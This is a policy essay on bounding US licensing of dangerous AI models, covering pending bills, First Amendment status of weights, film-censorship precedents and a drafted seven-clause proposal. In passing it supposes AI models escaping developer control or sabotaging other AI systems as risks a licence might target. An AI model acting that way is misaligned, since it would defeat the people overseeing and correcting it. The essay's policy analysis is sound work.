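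By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the July FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a separate kill-switch bill. Senators told Stanciuc that they did not expect any of these measures to advance.

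SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a full discussion draft on 2 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff, Trahan and the sponsors of SAFE get hearings, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass. If SAFE became law on 1 March 2027, the emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other rules would not apply until September 2028. During those 18 months, officials could halt a model even though the standards meant to help developers recognize a safe one would not yet be in place.

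## How proponents can state the limits of what they seek

Someone who wants to license a few dangerous models and nothing else must word that limit so that officials, judges and later legislators find it hard to stretch. Free-speech law is a good source of methods, because American courts have long dealt with officials who decide what people may publish. Lawyers disagree about whether that law protects model weights.

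### Whether weights are speech

A licensing law could restrict a model's training code, its weights, or the answers users receive. Code has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection because of Bernstein's and Junger's lawsuits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect training algorithms as well, because engineers write them in readable programming languages and discuss them with each other. They think weights are less likely to be protected, because people don't discuss individual parameters and the numbers give instructions to a machine, much like the object code that the judges in Bernstein's case did not protect. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the same distinction between code and weights.

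Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. A skyscraper's plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but that does not give its fire exits First Amendment protection. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts are harder to separate than a building's.

An article in Lawfare makes that difference the main argument for protection. It argues that language models have a claim to being "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a rule and to draw it narrowly. Lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but they would have to specify precisely which part they were regulating.

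Other lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, thinks it does, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Salib (2024) argues that a system designed to produce almost any content expresses neither its user's thoughts nor its developer's, just as a child's speech is not her parents'. Another article in Lawfare gives the example of ChatGPT describing how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. Salib still expects some weaker protection when the government burdens speech indirectly by regulating the tools people use to speak.

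The functional argument is stronger for the weights themselves, because nearly everyone who downloads them runs them rather than reading them. But officials who refuse to license a model also block every harmless answer it would have given. A judge who accepted Barthold's argument about readers might ask why officials couldn't block only the dangerous answers.

A licensing law poses much less risk to research papers than to model weights. Mark and Scher think that if officials classified AI research, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a licence for releasing models if it has procedural safeguards. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction. In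 *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), MIRI calls the analysis a starting point because the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise.

### What the Supreme Court required of film censors

From 1916 nobody could release a film in Maryland until a state board had licensed it as "moral and proper". Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without applying. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but it prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction and set three conditions for licensing films:

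- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it is acceptable.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court's decision may only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

Maryland had set no such deadline and left it to exhibitors to appeal. In the only reported appeal that showed how long the process took, the film's distributor waited six months for a final ruling. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor's business is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge would.

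Suppose a company applies on 1 March to publish a model's weights, under a law that gives the agency 30 days to decide and the court 14 days to rule. By 31 March the agency must grant the licence or sue. If the agency sues, the company can't publish yet, but it will have an answer by 14 April. Without these safeguards, the company would have to sue the agency and prove its own model safe, with no idea how long that might take.

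If a Baltimore cinema showed a film for a week before a judge banned it, the harm was limited and the showings could stop, but nobody can recall model weights after even an hour online. The safeguards partly allow for this, since the agency can prevent publication during the court's short review. The burden of proof is a bigger problem. Tests for dangerous capabilities are still unreliable, so an agency might correctly believe that a model is dangerous but fail to prove it in two weeks. Congress could require substantial evidence instead of near certainty, but some dangerous models would still get through.

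Film licensing continued after the ruling. Maryland rewrote its procedure and kept its licensing board until 1981. The safeguards also might not apply to model weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city did not need them when it required permits for large gatherings in a park, because the permit rules did not depend on what people planned to say. The government could similarly argue that a model licence depends on what a model can do, not on any ideas it expresses.

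Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. Supporters of licensing have a selfish reason to agree, because a law with these protections is more likely to survive if courts later decide that weights are speech. If courts decide the opposite, developers will have no constitutional safeguards against a slow or hostile agency, so they will depend entirely on the protections Congress wrote into the law.

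### What a bounded proposal should specify

The film safeguards limit how officials decide. A proposal also has to limit what they decide about, who can change the rules and how long the power lasts. Each item below guards against one way a narrow rule can expand.

| What to specify | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered and exempt | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, except those no more dangerous than one anyone can download | Vague words that officials can stretch |
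| Harm and evidence | Test results showing a higher risk of a mass-casualty attack | People coming to support licences because "AI is dangerous" |
| Deadline | Consent after 30 days of silence | Officials gaining a wider veto through delay |
| Published reasons | A written finding for every refusal | Small changes that nobody notices |
| Appeal | A judge's ruling within 14 days | Officials extending one refusal to the next case by loose analogy |
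| Political content | No conditions on the opinions a model expresses | Cheap new uses for an office that already exists |
| Papers and people | No power over research papers, jobs or travel | The steps from weights to code to papers, and from products to people |
| Changes in scope | Only Congress may widen the law | An agency repeatedly halving its compute threshold |
| End date | Three years, unless Congress renews the law | Habit, and lobbying by people who profit from the licence |

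Narrower wording can sometimes be easier to extend. An exemption for all open-weight models, for example, would create the loophole described earlier, while one for models no more dangerous than those already available would give companies much less room to avoid the law.

Approving models automatically when an agency misses its deadline carries a risk too. Suppose the agency can review 10 models a month but receives 40 applications. If it missed the deadline for the other 30, their developers could release them untested. Congress could allow more time to review open-weight models and charge application fees to fund enough examiners. If it did neither, the deadline might protect developers but endanger the public.

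Published reasons matter because a company can't contest a rule it hasn't seen. Conner points out that because the administration's current framework is secret, it is unclear even whether companies may share models with foreign governments. If a finding contains details that would help an attacker, officials could leave them out of the published version and show them only to the judge.

A small developer might also struggle to challenge an agency that uses powerful AI to prepare its case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that any person or organisation facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Since the agency would be testing the model in dispute, a licensing law could let the developer use that model for its appeal.

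Maryland's film board showed why even a law about weapons needs the bar on political conditions. In March 1917 the board approved *War Brides*, a pacifist film. After the United States entered the First World War, the board banned it because it might discourage men from enlisting. The state's attorney general reasoned that films meant to obstruct recruitment harmed public morals, and a Baltimore court upheld the ban. The law's wording had not changed, but officials were now using its decency test to judge whether a film supported the war.

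An AI licence could be more tempting to misuse. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, says the documents that encode a model's values offer the most leverage over its behaviour, and warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. The Center for American Progress, which fears secret conditions of this kind, notes that President Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". A drafter could let officials consider what people might do with a model but bar them from considering the opinions it expresses.

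With an end date, the licensing requirement expires unless supporters win another vote, whereas a permanent law stays in force until opponents win a vote to repeal it. The law should also rule out extension by emergency declaration, because such a declaration kept patent secrecy orders from lapsing for almost three decades.

### A worked rewrite

"Dangerous models should need a licence" is a demand that many people could support, but each of them might mean something different by it. It gives no definition of danger and could apply to training, release or research. A bounded version might contain these clauses:

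1. A developer needs a licence to release a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or to publish its weights. The law exempts a model that does no better, on the agency's published tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, than a model anyone can already download.
2. The agency may refuse a licence only if test results show that the release would substantially raise the risk of a biological attack or cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
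3. The agency has 30 days to decide, or 60 if the developer plans to publish the weights. If it does nothing in that time, the developer may go ahead.
4. To refuse, the agency must publish its reasons and ask a federal court to uphold the refusal. The agency bears the burden of proof, and the refusal lapses if the court has not upheld it within 14 days.
5. The agency may not set conditions on the opinions a model expresses. It has no power over research papers, training code, or where researchers work and travel.
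6. The agency may exempt more models, but only Congress may cover more of them or add grounds for refusal.
7. The law expires after three years unless Congress renews it. No declaration of emergency extends it.

A company that applied on 1 March would have a final answer by 14 April for a hosted model and by 14 May for open weights. Some supporters would want to add other dangers, such as chemical weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The proposal would still be limited as long as they named each danger and said what evidence would prove it.

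Suppose an official wants to use this law against a homework tutor built on a large model. The tutor writes decent code, so the official calls it a cyberattack risk. The law exempts the tutor if it does no better on the tests than a model people can already download. If it does slightly better, the outcome depends on what "substantially" means. The official could run twenty tests and report only the most alarming result. If each test had a 5% chance of showing a large gain by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. To prevent this, the drafter should require the agency to choose its tests in advance and publish every result.

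An agency official could also get around the deadline by telling the company on the 29th day that its application is incomplete and that the 30 days will restart once it sends more data. Clause 3 doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. The drafter could give the agency five days to list anything missing and let it pause the 30-day period only once.

Informal pressure on a company is the hardest kind to stop. An official might telephone the company and ask it to withdraw its application until after an election, or to soften the model's answers about tariffs, and mention that its Pentagon contract is due for renewal. Because the agency has neither refused a licence nor attached a condition to one, the company has nothing to appeal. An article in Lawfare warns that the government can impose a licensing mandate through its purchasing even when an order disclaims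 one. The drafter could forbid officials to make a contract depend on what a company releases to other customers, require them to record every contact about a pending application, and let the company sue. But a company that depends on the government for billions of dollars may still prefer to do what the official asks.

### Where the limits can fail

A limit written as a disclaimer, such as "Nothing in this Act authorises a licence for research papers", leaves officials free to look for that authority in another law, as Commerce did ten days after the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing. A researcher could ask a judge to enforce a prohibition, such as "No federal official may require permission to publish a research paper about AI, under this or any other law". The drafter would still have to decide whether to make exceptions for classified government work and nuclear secrets, and officials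 could interpret each one too broadly.

A later Congress can repeal any of these limits, because no Congress can bind the next one by ordinary statute. The Constitution gives some of them extra support. If Mark and Scher are right, researchers could still win in court after Congress repealed the clause protecting papers. But if Congress repealed the exemption for weaker open-weight models, their developers might have no constitutional claim. People therefore have less reason to fear a licence for papers than a licence for all weights.

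Tight limits can also make a law useless against a danger that nobody foresaw. Under the worked proposal, if a model in 2028 proved able to sabotage other AI systems, the agency could not refuse it a licence on that ground until Congress acted. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and wants one that can react boldly and flexibly to breakthroughs. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of a company's compliance work could go to requirements that matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary rules.

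To limit this problem, Congress could let the agency add a new danger to the list for 90 days if it published its evidence. The addition would then lapse unless Congress approved it, and the agency could not add the same danger again without new facts. This would give the agency back some of the discretion the limits were meant to remove, but only for a fixed period and in public.

The earlier slippery-slope calculation also applies to the choice between a loose licence and a bounded one. The loose licence did 10 units of good and raised the chance of a rule that would do 100 units of harm by 7 percentage points, for a net benefit of 3 units. Suppose tight limits reduce the good to 8 units because they let some dangerous models through. The limits are then worth having only if they cut the added chance of the harmful rule below 5 points. If they cut it to 3 points, the net benefit rises to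 5 units. If officials find ways round the limits and the added chance is still 6 points, the net benefit falls to 2 units, less than under the loose licence.

Courts are the most obvious way to enforce limits. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think licensing would therefore need a new statute. The same doctrine could later stop an agency from stretching that statute. But *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that sufficiently unacceptable rulings on AI "will get worked around, overridden or ignored". That seems most likely in a crisis, when officials sincerely believe that a model could kill many people. In quieter times, deadlines and end dates may be more reliable than courts, because they take effect even if no judge acts.

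Supporters of a licence can also promise publicly to oppose particular extensions of it. To be useful, the promise has to specify both the extension and how they would respond, such as "If a bill would require permission to publish AI research papers, we will testify against it, and if it passes we will call for the repeal of the licence." Reporters could easily check whether they kept that promise, whereas "We don't want overreach" commits them to nothing.

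Such promises matter most when they come from people who would be tempted to break them. In the invented electorate described earlier, a licence for all models beat a closed-only licence by 70 to 30. The 30% whose first choice was the closed-only licence already voted against the extension, so their promise would change nothing. For the closed-only licence to win, more than half of the 40% who wanted to license open weights too would have to promise to resist the extension and keep their word.

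### What proponents have said they want

In his June essay, Amodei proposed the blocking power that Anthropic endorsed again after the export order, with some of the limits listed above. Models above a compute threshold would be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only over these risks.

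The automated-research category is the easiest of the four to stretch, because almost any model that writes good code can speed up AI research a little. The essay also gives no deadline for the government's decision, no end date and no rule on who could add a fifth risk, though Anthropic published a separate legislative proposal with it.

Amodei compared today's models to cars, aircraft and medicines, but wrote openly that future ones might be more like nuclear materials and need "more aggressive regulatory measures". He did not want to impose those measures yet, but wanted to lay the foundations for a faster response. Readers of his essay would at least know what the next step might be and what he thought would justify it, though a critic could quote the passage as proof that the licence is a first step.

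Proponents may state their limits honestly and still come to want more within months. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could act only against a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. A general slowdown would also delay models that nobody had found dangerous. Amodei said he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because of how fast AI had been advancing since the summer. Congress had not passed a licensing law in the meantime, so the change was not the result of a slippery slope from a narrow law.

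In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) combines proposed principles for legislation with steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. A company that slows its own work can test whether a slowdown is practical before anyone writes one into law, without giving officials new power. But it can also resume full speed at any time, which is why people worried about the danger want legislation too.

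In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks who should decide the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason for a proposal to specify who sets the limits and to prevent the regulated companies from controlling them, though it doesn't show that Amodei's concern is insincere.

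Critics have also questioned Amodei's denial that Anthropic wants to ban open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The fairness of that accusation depends largely on whether the safety tests Amodei wants would require a model's refusals to survive retraining. Proponents could make their position more credible by naming an existing open-weight model that would pass the proposed tests and one that would fail. Readers could then judge the proposal's effect without guessing at the company's motives.

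MIRI's aims are much broader. In 2025 it published a draft treaty that would explicitly limit AI research as well as the models themselves. Mark and Scher explain such limits by comparing AI chips to the fuel for a nuclear bomb and better algorithms to the physics behind it. They describe a system in which government agencies could classify AI research, including work done outside government, and punish people who published it. They call this a sound policy, though they don't argue that it should be a priority.

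MIRI has already stated the aim that critics of licensing fear, so critics can object to it without a slippery-slope argument. They can argue that the limits would stop useful science, that countries would cheat, or that American courts would strike down the domestic version. MIRI's supporters can answer that if a new training method could let anyone build an uncontrollable AI, licensing finished models would come too late.

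Volokh's rule of thumb is to distrust a modest proposal when its backers want a drastic one, so if MIRI is open about its broad aim, its support could make a narrow licence harder to pass. MIRI might be tempted to ask only for the licence and keep quiet about the rest. But if reporters later discovered a hidden plan to restrict research, voters would have reason to doubt every other group that promised to stop at a licence, including those that meant it.

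A group that eventually hopes to restrict research can still support a narrow licence honestly. It could state that goal, explain that this bill does not restrict research, and say that it will seek such restrictions only through a separate treaty or an open vote in Congress. It could also promise to oppose any official who tries to restrict research by reinterpreting the licence. Opponents would still disagree with the group's goal, but they would know when and where they could vote against it.
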